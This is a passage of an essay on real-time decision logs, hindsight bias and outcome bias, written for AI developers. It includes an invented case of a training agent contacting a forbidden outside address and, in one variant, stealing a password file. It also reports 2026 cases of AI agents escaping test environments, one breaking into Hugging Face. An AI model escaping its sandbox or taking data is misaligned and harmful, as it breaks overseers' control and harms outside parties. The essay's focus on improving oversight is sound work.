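# Real-time decision logs and what AI developers can learn from them

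## What is a real-time decision log?

A real-time decision log is a dated record that people keep while they are making decisions, before anyone knows the outcome. The decision-maker, or a colleague beside them, writes down what the decision-maker knows, which options they see, what they choose and why. If they later change course, a new entry gives the reason and the old one is left unaltered. British detectives and emergency commanders keep logs like this. Companies that build large AI models face similar decisions, such as whether to stop a training run that is behaving strangely, or whether to release or withdraw a model. Outsiders learn about most of those decisions, if at all, from documents the companies write afterwards.

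The two invented texts below show the difference by describing the same decision. In both, a company is training an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) on computers with no internet access when an alarm goes off at 01:41.

> *Invented log entry, 3 March, 02:00.* I am the on-call responder, and the research lead is on the phone. The agent has sent eleven requests to an outside address it should not be able to reach. None has contained a password or key so far. We don't know how it is getting out or whether other runs have the same gap, and this alarm has gone off twice this week for nothing. Stopping the run now (option A) is safest, but we would lose about nine hours of training and the live process that would show us the route out. Blocking the one address and watching the run (option B) keeps the evidence, but if there is a second way out we may see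 it too late. I chose B, and the research lead agrees. I am about 60/40 and would not argue hard with someone who wanted A. We will stop the run without asking again if a second outside address appears, a request contains a key, or the network team has not found the route by 03:00.

> *Invented sentence from a report written one month later*
>
> On 3 March, responders investigated an alert about unauthorised internet access and stopped the affected training run at 02:52.

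The second text is accurate, but a reader would probably take the 52 minutes after 02:00 for the time the investigation needed, when the responder had in fact decided to let the run continue. It omits the reasons for that choice, the case for stopping, the two false alarms, the 60/40 judgement and the worry about other runs. It also omits the condition for reversing the decision, which is the part a colleague could learn most from. With that condition, a colleague can check whether the responder stopped the run at 02:52 because a second address had appeared, as the entry prescribed, or whether somebody overruled the plan. The words "unauthorised" and "affected" also reflect knowledge that nobody had at 02:00, when this could still have been the third false alarm of the week.

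The report has the advantage that, a month later, the company knows how the agent got out, while some of what the responder believed that night may have been wrong. But the same knowledge makes it harder to judge the responder's choice fairly. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how likely or foreseeable it was beforehand, which is called hindsight bias. They also tend to judge the quality of a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decider knew when making it, which is called outcome bias.

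### Five kinds of record

An AI developer produces a great deal of writing around any serious decision, and most of it is something other than a decision log.

| Record | Who writes it | When | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| System log | Software, automatically | While the system runs | Engineers and security staff |
| Chat and email | Anyone involved | During the events | The colleagues they are talking to |
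| Decision log | The person who decides, or a note-taker | At the decision, or minutes later | Whoever takes over, and later reviewers |
| Incident report | Staff of the organisation, sometimes with outside investigators | Days to months after the incident | Managers, customers, regulators, the public |
| System card | The developer's research, safety and policy staff | At the release of a model | Users, outside researchers, regulators |

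A system log is an automatic record of what software or an AI agent did. In the invented case it would contain the eleven requests, the alarm, the blocking of the address and the command that ended the run, each timed to the second. A reader could work out that the run went on for most of an hour after the block, but not that anyone had considered stopping it. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that when organisations use algorithms to decide on such things as welfare or credit, technical records cannot give enough information about the human side of the process. They call it "unwitting opacity" when the people responsible do not think to record how the organisation came to act as it did. That seems a likelier reason for missing decision logs than concealment, at least much of the time.

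Chat and email contain reasoning, often a lot of it, but it is scattered over many threads, and people write it to get something done in the next ten minutes. Nobody in a chat has to describe the option they rejected, and the phone call to the research lead isn't recorded there.

These first three, including the decision log, are contemporaneous records that people or machines made while events were happening, before the outcome was clear. An incident report, which software engineers call a postmortem, is a retrospective account, as interviews and memoirs are. An organisation writes it after an incident to explain what happened and what the organisation will change. The system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe what the model can do, how the developer tested it and which safeguards it has, is harder to classify. Its authors do not yet know how the release will go,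 so they have had little chance to be influenced by hindsight. But the company has already decided to release the model by the time the card appears, and it wants to reassure the card's readers.

### Where the practice comes from

In the UK, detectives who lead serious-crime investigations have to keep decision logs. *Analysing decision logs to understand decision-making in serious crime investigations* (Dando and Ormerod, 2017) describes these as sequentially numbered books in which each decision has its own page, with the time, date and deciding officer's signature. The paper cites 1999 guidance from a committee of the Association of Chief Police Officers. The Home Office, the UK interior ministry, has had its own guidance, *Case decision logs*, for the criminal investigations it runs.

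Many police forces now keep decision logs electronically. The police terms "policy file" and "policy log" mean much the same thing. Surrey Police and Sussex Police's *The Recording of Investigative Policy Decisions and Maintenance of Investigative Policy Logs* (2024) tells lead detectives to use systems that timestamp each entry and then lock it, and forbids any format that someone could edit after the decision. The expected readers are the victim's family, outside reviewers, and the investigating team, who take their direction from the file. Decisions about covert tactics go into a second file with restricted access. Advice from the College of Policing, the professional body for policing, describes the purpose as "putting a future person in your shoes at that time", with the information the officer then had. It says that not every decision needs an entry and ties the level of detail to the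 risk.

Fire, police and ambulance commanders who make decisions together at the scene of an emergency keep a joint log, under rules from JESIP, the UK scheme for helping those services work together. The form in JESIP's *Joint Decision Log* (2016) has boxes for the situation, the risks, the policies considered, the options, and the decision with its rationale, including what the commanders think will happen. A sixth box, for a later review, has room for the time and the result, which keeps the outcome separate from the reasons. Under JESIP's *Joint Decision Logging* (2022), commanders make the entry at the first reasonable opportunity and explain any delay of more than a few minutes. They strike out a mistake with a single line, so that it stays readable, and initial it. They also rule through blank space, presumably so that nobody can fill it in afterwards.

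Drug research developed a similar rule separately. In 1978 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final regulations on laboratory practice, which require staff to record data "directly, promptly, and legibly in ink" and to date and sign each entry on the day they make it. In the early 1990s the FDA official Stan Woollen came up with the acronym ALCOA (attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original, accurate) to help him remember the qualities of good data while giving talks, as he recounts in *Data Quality and the Origin of ALCOA* (2010). The current international standard for drug trials, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), includes these five qualities and adds "complete". It also requires any change to a source record to be traceable and to leave the original entry visible.

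The analogy with AI developers is looser here than in policing, because the drug rule mainly protects observations, such as a blood pressure reading or a rash, which are simpler to record than judgements. The guideline does address decisions in one place, where it requires committees whose work could affect participants' safety or the reliability of results to have written procedures and document their decisions.

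Some people keep a private version, called a decision journal, to improve their own judgement. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Keeping A Decision Journal* quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recommending the practice because people looking back on their own decisions "tilt" the story in their favour. Unlike a journal kept for oneself, an organisation's log has to make sense to people who were not there when the decisions were made.

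### Decisions, dilemmas and reversals

A log's main content is decisions, including decisions to do nothing. The College of Policing's *Record keeping* (2026) asks commanders for an audit trail that covers "both activity and inactivity", and the Surrey and Sussex policy calls it critical to record why officers did not pursue a line of enquiry. Inaction is the easiest thing to leave out of a later account because it produces no event to put in a timeline. In the invented case, letting the run continue was the most consequential choice of the night, and it is missing from the report.

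A dilemma is a decision between closely matched options. To record one, the writer has to explain the case for the rejected option in terms its supporters would accept. Otherwise a later reader sees only the choice and its justification, and can't tell whether the decision was hard.

A reversal is a recorded change to an earlier decision, with the reason for the change. If a second outside address had shown up at 02:50, the responder would have written a new entry recording that fact and stopped the run. The 02:00 entry would stay as it was, including its 60/40 figure.

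One of the police cases that Dando and Ormerod describe has all three. A man lay dead in a park with head injuries. The first lead detective treated the case as murder by a stranger. When a pathologist reported that the wounds were consistent with a fall, the detective wrote that the pathologist's contribution was unreliable and should be ignored. A second detective, who had less than two years' experience of leading investigations, then took over. Ten hours after the police learned of the death, he noted that they were uncertain of the cause. By about twenty hours he had written down three possible explanations: a deliberate push during a robbery, a fall, with the man's property mislaid rather than stolen, or a fall after which somebody stole from him as he lay there. He then decided to keep the same resources on the case as for a murder, and wrote that it was unclear whether the man had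 been pushed or had fallen.

His death was an accident, and nobody had robbed him. A one-line summary ("police investigated a death in a park and found it to be accidental") would be accurate, but a trainee detective would learn nothing from it. From the log, a reviewer can see where the first officer dismissed the evidence that turned out to matter. The reviewer can also see that the second officer's caution about staffing was reasonable given what he knew, even though there had been no murder.

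Dando and Ormerod chose that case to illustrate a theme, and the sixty logs they studied, from two police forces, were uneven. Some detectives wrote down every hypothesis and piece of evidence, while others wrote very little, although the law required the log. The researchers could not tell whether officers had considered more possibilities than they recorded. They also blame the format, in which officers enter the decision before the rationale, because they think it discourages people from thinking through alternatives. JESIP's form puts the options before the decision. This small difference in layout may matter a good deal for dilemmas, because someone who has already written down the answer has little reason to argue against it.

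### Who decides at an AI developer

The officer in charge is the obvious author of a police log, but AI developers spread the authority to decide over several levels, which work at very different speeds. OpenAI has described its arrangement in some detail, though other developers may divide the work differently.

On-call responders, the engineers and security staff who answer alarms at any hour, make the fastest decisions. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September 2026 a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfigured part of the network. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Responders may also decide not to intervene. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into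 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an alarm about two weeks earlier had led responders to unexpected agent activity in the same kind of test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

Research leads are also involved at this point. They planned the training run or test, know what would be lost if it were interrupted, and usually want the results. A responder at two in the morning is likely to call one of them, as in the invented entry.

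The decisions above them take days or weeks. The typical one is a deployment decision: whether to release, delay, restrict, pause or withdraw a model, including its use inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (employees use it for practical work) and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

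OpenAI has a standing internal body for the most dangerous capabilities, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from different parts of the company. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group's recommendations range from approving a deployment to asking for more evaluation or stronger protections. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for severe risks, leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations", and a committee of the board, the Safety and Security Committee, oversees those decisions. An outsider who knows only that a model was released cannot tell whether the group recommended the release or recommended a delay that executives rejected.

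Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the framework was under revision. In November OpenAI still named the same two bodies, but in looser terms. It said its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, without specifying which ones. The technical report on the July incident also contains a promise to "clarify decision rights" over pausing or ending an activity, isolating systems, notifying outsiders and approving a restart. This suggests that during the summer not everyone was clear about who could order a stop.

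Under College of Policing guidance, each level of police command keeps its own log. If OpenAI followed this rule, the responder would keep a log minute by minute and the advisory group would keep one week by week. The executives would keep a third, with an entry for each recommendation they accepted or turned down.

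## What does knowing the outcome do to an incident report?

The people who write an incident report know how the events ended, unlike the people involved at the time. Since the 1970s psychologists have measured how this difference affects judgement, usually by giving two groups the same facts and telling only one group the outcome. They have found hindsight bias and outcome bias. The average effects are modest, and most of the experiments used students and short written cases rather than investigators and real incidents.

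### How likely the outcome looks

The standard experiment is Baruch Fischhoff's from 1975, reprinted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage was about a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. It came with four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that gave a different outcome to each group as the true one, so three of the four received a false ending. Everyone then divided 100% among the outcomes according to how probable each had been, given the passage.

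Students who weren't told the outcome gave the British a 34% chance of winning, while students who had read that the British won gave them 57%. False outcomes had a similar effect. Students who weren't told the outcome gave the Gurkhas a 21% chance of winning, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave them 38%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in all of them the students told an outcome rated it more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

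Learning the outcome changed the odds people gave more when the outcome had seemed unlikely. *Hindsight Bias among Physicians Weighing the Likelihood of Diagnoses* (Arkes et al., 1981) found a similar pattern when 75 physicians assessed a patient with swollen joints. The bias appeared only for the two diagnoses considered least likely by physicians who hadn't been told the answer. This is a problem for incident reports because a serious incident is usually one that the people involved thought improbable.

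Fischhoff's students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each statement in the passage was to the outcome. The statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 4.3 among students who weren't told the outcome, 5.8 among those who read that the British had won and 4.1 among those who read that the Gurkhas had. Someone writing an incident report makes the same kind of judgement when choosing a dozen events for the timeline from thousands of lines in a system log.

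Investigators may be unable to set the outcome aside even when they try. Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened, and their estimates still shifted by 9.2 points. He asked another 94 to guess the answers of students who had not known the outcome, and the shift was 8.7 points. This second task is roughly what an investigator does when asking what a responder could have foreseen. Neither shift was reliably smaller than the original 10.8.

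Interviewing the responder doesn't solve the problem either, because people also misremember what they expected. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. After the trips, they unexpectedly asked the students to write down their original estimates again, reconstructing any they had forgotten.

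The researchers counted how many students misremembered their predictions mostly in the direction of having known the outcome all along. After two weeks, 67% remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, and after three to six months, 84% did. Random errors would have put each figure at about 50%. The bias was much weaker for events the students thought had not happened. The groups were small, with 23 to 41 people answering the second time, and the difference between the short and long delays narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

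Those percentages are shares of people and don't measure the size of their errors, which could be large. Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the typical answers for events that students believed had happened. At the lower end of that line, a student who had originally given an event a 0% chance would remember giving it 54%. Estimates at the ends of a fitted line are rough, but an error half that size would still matter in an incident review. A responder who was 60/40 in favour of letting a run continue could sincerely tell an investigator two months later that they had leaned towards stopping it.

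### How good the decision looks

Outcome bias can appear even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) isolated it by stating the odds. In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the case, and the man dies in the other.

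Twenty undergraduates rated the physician's decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable). The average was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs of medical cases, the gap averaged 0.70 points. The students had all the information the physician had, including the 8%, so the death gave them no new evidence about his thinking. When asked, participants in the experiments said that outcomes should not count.

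Twenty people is a tiny sample, and each of them rated both versions of every case, some distance apart in the questionnaire. Many said they had remembered their first answer and repeated it, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) reran the experiment online with 692 participants and found the effect again. This time, no participant rated both versions of a case.

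Professional reviewers are also prone to outcome bias. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which anaesthesia had harmed a patient. They wrote a second version of each case that described identical care but changed the harm from temporary to permanent, or the reverse. They then asked 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study, whether the care had been appropriate. Changing the harm from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points. Of these experiments, this one most resembles an incident review, because experts judged colleagues in their own field from a written file.

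In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995), some participants took part in a mock hearing on whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 76% concluded that a flood was too unlikely to justify it. Others received matching evidence as jurors in a mock trial set after a flood, and 57% of them found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. Both biases probably contributed, since the jurors also thought the flood had been more probable than the hearing participants did.

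Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be fair evidence about a decision. If a space shuttle explodes, an outsider who knows nothing else can reasonably suspect that somebody decided badly, because the explosion is the only clue to what the managers knew. Outcomes stop being useful evidence as the person judging learns more of what the decider knew. Most readers of an incident report are in nearly the same position as that outsider. If they could read the log entry that the responder wrote during the incident, they would no longer need the outcome as a clue. This may be the best argument for decision logs in this literature, because it holds even if every reader is perfectly rational.

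### How large the effects are

Two meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) found average hindsight effects of similar size, using different measures. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) pooled 122 studies in *The hindsight bias* and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it more likely, which they call small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) pooled 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* and found a standardised difference (d) of 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. This measure is the gap between two groups divided by the typical spread of answers within a group.

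With two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.17 converts to a d of about 0.35. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.39 means about 65% of the people who know an outcome will rate it as more likely than the average person who doesn't know it. Without any bias, the figure would be 50%. Many people in these experiments therefore showed little or no bias, and a few showed a lot.

The meta-analyses contain other evidence that the problem is smaller than its reputation. Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for almanac questions (such as the distance between two cities) than for real events and case histories, and larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. An incident review deals with a real event that ended badly, so 0.39 may be too high for it. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated how many people would decide differently because of the bias. Their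 estimates ranged from nobody to somewhere between 7% and 27%, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome.

Recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. With 890 participants, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which students had to ignore the outcome, and found an average effect size of d = 0.60. In a second study, with 608 people, they reproduced a related 1977 experiment, for which FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* gives a d of 0.40.

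The other two replications in the first entry failed. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda et al., 2025), a preregistered study of 431 people in Brazil, found no significant difference between people who were told the outcome and people who weren't. An exploratory analysis that pooled all the comparisons gave an effect size of d = 0.12. The other failed replication, Pinto (2024), also combined Fischhoff's experiment with questions about depressive symptoms, and its main finding is worded almost identically. The two may well use the same data, in which case the entry contains one successful replication and one failed one.

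It seems safe to conclude that the bias exists and is modest on average. Caplan's 31-point result is large, but it comes from a single study and concerns outcome bias. The average is also a poor guide to any one incident report, which a few people write once about one event. If those few are strongly biased, their account is still the one everyone else reads.

### How the biases appear in a report's wording

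*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of the research, divides the bias into three components. The first is memory distortion, which is misremembering an earlier judgement. The second is inevitability, the belief that events could not have gone otherwise. The third is foreseeability, the belief that one could have seen the outcome coming oneself.

The invented case of 3 March can illustrate all three if we change its ending. Suppose the agent did have a second way out and used it at 02:50 to copy a file of passwords. The table compares sentences that a later report might contain with the entry from 02:00.

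| Component | The belief, in Roese and Vohs's words | Invented wording in a report | What the responder wrote at 02:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted memory | "I said it would happen" | "The responder had expected a second route out." | A second route was possible, and the responder was 60/40 for letting the run continue |
| Inevitability | "It had to happen" | "With the network misconfigured, a breach was only a matter of time." | Nobody knew how the agent was getting out, and the alarm had gone off twice that week for nothing |
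| Foreseeability | "I knew it would happen" | "Any experienced responder would have recognised the eleven requests as an escape attempt." | None of the eleven requests had contained a password or key |

None of the three sentences is a lie, and a careful editor might approve them all. Such sentences also make a report read well. According to Roese and Vohs, people show more hindsight bias when they can tell a better story about an event, because a beginning, a middle and an end make the sequence seem obvious. A surprising outcome also increases the bias, provided people find an explanation that resolves the surprise, and incident reports are written mainly to find that explanation.

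The direction of the error can depend on who is writing. Some studies have found less hindsight bias after a bad outcome, and others have found more. One explanation that Roese and Vohs discuss is that people who were in control of a situation protect themselves by claiming that nobody could have seen the outcome coming, while bystanders like to think they did. If this is right, a company will tend to describe an incident as unforeseeable in its own report and its critics will tend to call it obvious, though the 60/40 judgement supports neither description.

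Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, finds similar habits in real accident investigations. One of his examples is the airliner that flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The official report explained the crew's errors partly by their hurry to land, citing remarks from the cockpit recording such as the captain's request to keep the speed up during the descent and, ten minutes later, the crew's agreement to use a different runway. Dekker objects that the investigators picked these remarks out of more than half an hour of conversation. He argues that the pilots had a separate reason for each remark and that the investigators added the theme connecting them.

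Investigators also list what would have prevented the accident. A US report on another crash gave the nose angle and engine thrust with which the aircraft could have escaped the wind that brought it down. Such a list can help engineers design countermeasures, but it doesn't explain why the pilots did something else. It also presents continuous activity as a series of wrong choices, when the pilots may not have experienced any of those moments as a choice.

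The third habit is to compare what people did with what they should have done. After the Cali crash, the aircraft's manufacturer listed the instruments that would have shown the crew they were turning left, towards the mountains. Dekker replies that people busy with several other tasks can fail to notice information that is physically present. Investigators can also nearly always find a written rule that somebody broke, but people depart from the rules on uneventful days too, so a broken rule explains little by itself.

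Dekker wants investigators to work out why an action made sense to the person at the time, given what that person could see and was trying to do. He argues from examples and does not measure how often reports go wrong in these ways. Poor reasoning can also seem sensible to the person doing it, as it presumably did to the detective who dismissed the pathologist's evidence in the park case. An investigator therefore has to reconstruct the decision first and then judge it.

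To reconstruct an incident, investigators need evidence of what people were thinking. Dekker says they have to piece it together from many sources because they are almost never present at the events. The Cali investigators at least had the cockpit recording, while an AI developer without a decision log has the chat messages and people's memories.

### When learning from the outcome is reasonable

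Companies should learn from incidents, and some of what looks like hindsight bias is ordinary learning. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. After two reds and two blues, the best estimate of the chance that the next ball is blue is 50%. If the fifth ball is blue, the estimate should rise. It rises to 4/7, or about 57%, if every mixture was equally plausible at the start.

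The new figure is right for the sixth draw, but a person who said 50% before the fifth was also right. According to Roese and Vohs, knowledge gained from an outcome is useful for present actions and future plans, but leads to error when people use it to assess somebody who did not have it. People usually need an incident report both to decide what to repair and to judge whether those involved acted sensibly. Decisions about repairs should draw on everything learned since the incident, while judgements of people should rest only on what was available on the night. Mixing the two in one paragraph causes trouble. In "responders missed the misconfiguration", for example, "missed" is a judgement about the night, but "misconfiguration" is a discovery made afterwards.

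The bias can also hinder learning, because people who feel they knew it all along see little reason to change how they make forecasts. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a reflection on Fischhoff's paper, calls this a form of overconfidence, in which seeing the past as unsurprising leads people to be surprised often in the future.

### What reduces the bias

Telling people to disregard the outcome does very little to reduce its influence. In Fischhoff's experiments, it reduced the average shift from 10.8 points to 9.2. Kamin and Rachlinski gave a third group of mock jurors an explicit warning about hindsight in the judge's instructions, and 56% of them found the city negligent, compared with 57% without the warning. A sentence at the top of an incident report acknowledging the benefit of hindsight is therefore unlikely to change how anyone reads the rest.

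Asking people to explain how things could have turned out differently works better. In one study that Roese and Vohs describe, physicians who already knew the correct diagnosis had to give a reason why each competing diagnosis might have been true. This reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The review advises stopping at two or three alternatives, because someone who struggles to think of ten may take the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were never plausible and become more convinced that the actual outcome was inevitable.

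Roese and Vohs call this strategy consistently effective, but Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce the bias did not have smaller effects than studies that didn't. The findings are compatible if their meta-analysis combined useful measures with useless ones such as warnings, but the disagreement is a reason not to expect much. Expertise doesn't reliably protect against the bias either. The 1991 meta-analysis linked expertise to a smaller bias, but the 2004 one, which defined experts more strictly, found no connection.

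To consider the alternatives, an incident report might include a short passage on how the same alarm could have been another false one, and what the responder would then have lost by stopping. A log makes this passage easier to write because the responder has already described the other possibilities while they were still open. It also helps with distorted memory, since anyone can look up the original 60/40 estimate. It does less to reduce the sense that the outcome was inevitable. A reader who knows the ending can read the 02:00 entry and still find the danger obvious. This is the argument for outcome-blind review, in which reviewers judge the entry before learning what happened next.

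### The alerts that led to nothing

Even a reviewer with no hindsight bias can draw the wrong conclusions from incident reports, because companies write them only when something goes wrong. Baron and Hershey remark that people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well.

Suppose responders at an AI developer judge in one year that 500 alerts do not require a shutdown, and two of those alerts precede an incident. The company investigates those two and publishes a report. It describes how, both times, an alarm went off, a responder looked at it and let the run continue, and an incident followed. To a reader, the warnings look decisive and the responders look careless. But the other 498 alerts led to nothing, so on the company's own experience, a responder who let a run continue had a 0.4% chance of being wrong.

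With a record of all 500, a reviewer can calculate that rate and check whether the two bad cases looked different at the time. Suppose that both happened at night and both involved a second outside address. The report on the two incidents would give these facts equal weight. The full record might show that 300 of the 500 alerts came at night but only 20 involved a second address. Two alerts chosen at random would both have come at night about 36% of the time, so the timing of the incidents would not be very surprising. The second address would be a much better clue, because the rate is 2 in 20 for alerts with that feature and 0 in 480 for the rest.

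A reviewer who checks enough features will always find one that the two incidents share, so they would need to test this clue on the following year's alerts. But without the other 498 alerts, they would have nothing to compare the two incidents with.

Whether the responders were right to let the runs continue depends on how much damage an incident does, as well as on the 0.4% chance of being wrong. Suppose that each shutdown costs $50,000 in lost computing time and would have prevented any incident that was coming. Stopping at all 500 alerts would have cost $25 million and prevented two incidents, so it would have been worthwhile if an incident does more than $12.5 million of damage on average. In general, at a rate of one incident per 250 alerts, stopping is worthwhile when an incident does more than 250 times as much damage as stopping costs. The harm from a leaked file of test results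 may be below that threshold, while the harm from an agent breaking into another company's servers could easily be above it.

If the second address proves to be a reliable clue, responders could have stopped only at those 20 alerts. That would have cost $1 million and prevented the same two incidents, which is worthwhile if each incident does more than $500,000 of damage. So the record of uneventful alerts may support a stricter rule for a small group of alerts and a more relaxed one for the others, even though it first appears to justify what the responders did.

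Two incidents in 500 alerts are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.4%, which means that stopping breaks even if an incident is somewhere between roughly 70 and 2,000 times as harmful as a shutdown. The 500 also include only the alerts at which responders chose not to stop. If they had already shut down the runs that looked most dangerous, the 0.4% applies to the milder cases that remained, and nobody can say how many incidents the shutdowns prevented. To interpret the rate, a reviewer would need to know why responders stopped some runs and let others continue.

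## How do accounts written afterwards differ from records made at the time?

A researcher who wants to measure what a later account has lost needs to compare it with a record made during the same events. Such pairs are rare for decisions but common in hospitals, where a machine may record a patient's blood pressure while a doctor also writes it down. The most precise evidence is therefore about measurements rather than reasons. Evidence from a study of fire commanders, a software outage and a government adviser's notebooks is closer to what a decision log would contain, but nobody has measured the gaps in it as exactly.

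### Anaesthesia charts

During an operation, the anaesthetist keeps a chart of the patient's blood pressure, heart rate, breathing and oxygen. *Automated charting of physiological variables in anesthesia* (Lerou, Dirksen and colleagues, 1988) compared handwritten and automatic charts of the same 30 eye operations in a Dutch hospital, totalling 2,412 minutes. The anaesthetists read their figures off a screen showing the same data the machine was charting, so nearly every difference between the two charts came from the person writing.

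The researchers counted a blood pressure as wrong if it differed from the machine's figure by more than 20%. Overall, the diastolic (lower) pressure was wrong for 11% of the time. In the first 15 minutes, while the anaesthetist was putting the patient to sleep, it was wrong for 26% of the time, and the chart had no blood oxygen figure for 62% of the time. In the last ten minutes, the figure for carbon dioxide in the patient's breath was missing for 76% of the time. In the calmer middle of the operation, no kind of gap or error exceeded 15%.

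The anaesthetists started the chart only after putting the patient to sleep, and in most cases they filled in blood pressure and heart rate from memory. The researchers concluded that the anaesthetists tended to remember the systolic (upper) pressure and enter a diastolic pressure that seemed to match it. Such guesses are hard to spot later because they look plausible. These charts were probably better than usual, since the operations were routine and the anaesthetists knew that somebody would check their records against a machine.

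Handwritten charts also make patients' blood pressure during surgery look steadier than it was. Reich, Wood and colleagues (2000), in *Arterial blood pressure and heart rate discrepancies*, compared 81 pairs of handwritten and computer charts from brain and nerve surgery. The highest blood pressures were lower on the handwritten charts, the lowest were higher, and the readings changed less from one five-minute interval to the next. The computer recorded the median of up to 20 readings for each interval, which already removes brief spikes, yet the handwritten charts were still smoother.

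*Smoothing Effect in Vital Sign Recordings* found no such flattening on wards where patients recover after surgery, and suggests that nurses there have time to write down readings as they take them. In *Man vs machine in emergency medicine*, staff who entered readings by hand took 7.7 minutes on average, compared with 0.6 minutes for an automatic system, yet 95% of their entries were correct, compared with 98% for the system, a difference that was not statistically significant. A delay of several minutes seems to do little harm unless people are also too busy to note anything down and have to reconstruct a whole sequence afterwards.

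The gap is far larger when staff must decide whether to report an event at all. Sanborn, Castro and colleagues (1996), in *Detection of intraoperative incidents by electronic scanning of computerized anesthesia records*, searched the automatic records of 5,454 operations for readings outside set limits. After two senior anaesthetists discarded false readings and harmless cases, 434 incidents remained, or about one for every 13 patients. The anaesthetists in the operating theatre had voluntarily reported 18 of them (4.1%), or about one for every 300 patients.

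The unreported incidents were not obviously trivial. Of the patients whose operations included an incident, 7.0% died in hospital, compared with 1.6% of the others. This suggests that a hospital would have wanted to know about the incidents, though it doesn't show that they caused the deaths, because sicker patients probably had more incidents.

Automatic charts can also be inaccurate, because averaging the readings understates brief changes. Lerou and colleagues tested this with a simulated patient whose heart rate fell from 103 to 57 beats a minute for one minute, and found that averaging could make the chart show a fall only to 81. During the real operations, anaesthetists noted three very short episodes by hand, one of them as "bradycardia 40 bpm during 15 s" (a slow heartbeat). The automatic chart showed only a dip at those points. The anaesthetists could pick out the brief events that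 mattered, though the machine was more reliable for the other 80 minutes.

### Times during a resuscitation

Hospitals judge their cardiac arrest teams partly by recorded times. *Real-time tablet-based resuscitation documentation by the team leader* compared a tablet application, on which team leaders logged each step as it happened, with a hospital's ordinary information system. The study was small, with about 20 sets of records judging by its statistics. The typical timing error was 38 seconds with the tablet and 2 minutes 51 seconds with the ordinary system. For the first dose of adrenaline, the errors were 8 seconds and 3 minutes 43 seconds. The tablet records were no more complete, however, as both groups documented 83% of the required items.

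Even an electronic record that staff are supposed to fill in as they work can misrepresent how a team performed. *Discrepancies between Retrospective Review of "Real-Time" Electronic Health Record Documentation* covers 52 cardiac arrests in one intensive care unit, each observed by a member of the team. According to the observers, 47 patients received adrenaline within five minutes, but the electronic records showed only 42. If the observers were right, the records made the staff look slower than they were.

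### Fire commanders on camera

Researchers can check the numbers on a chart against a machine's readings, but they have no such record of whether a person weighed the alternatives. The closest substitute is footage from a head-mounted camera. In *An investigation of operational decision making in situ*, Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) fitted these cameras to 23 commanders from six UK fire services and filmed them at 33 incidents, including a coach crash with more than 60 casualties and a house fire with someone thought to be locked inside.

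The national manual at the time expected commanders to assess the situation, form a plan, then carry it out. Two researchers, both fire officers, sorted what they saw into those three activities. Within 24 hours of each incident, the commander watched the footage and explained their thinking at the time, so the researchers could check their sorting.

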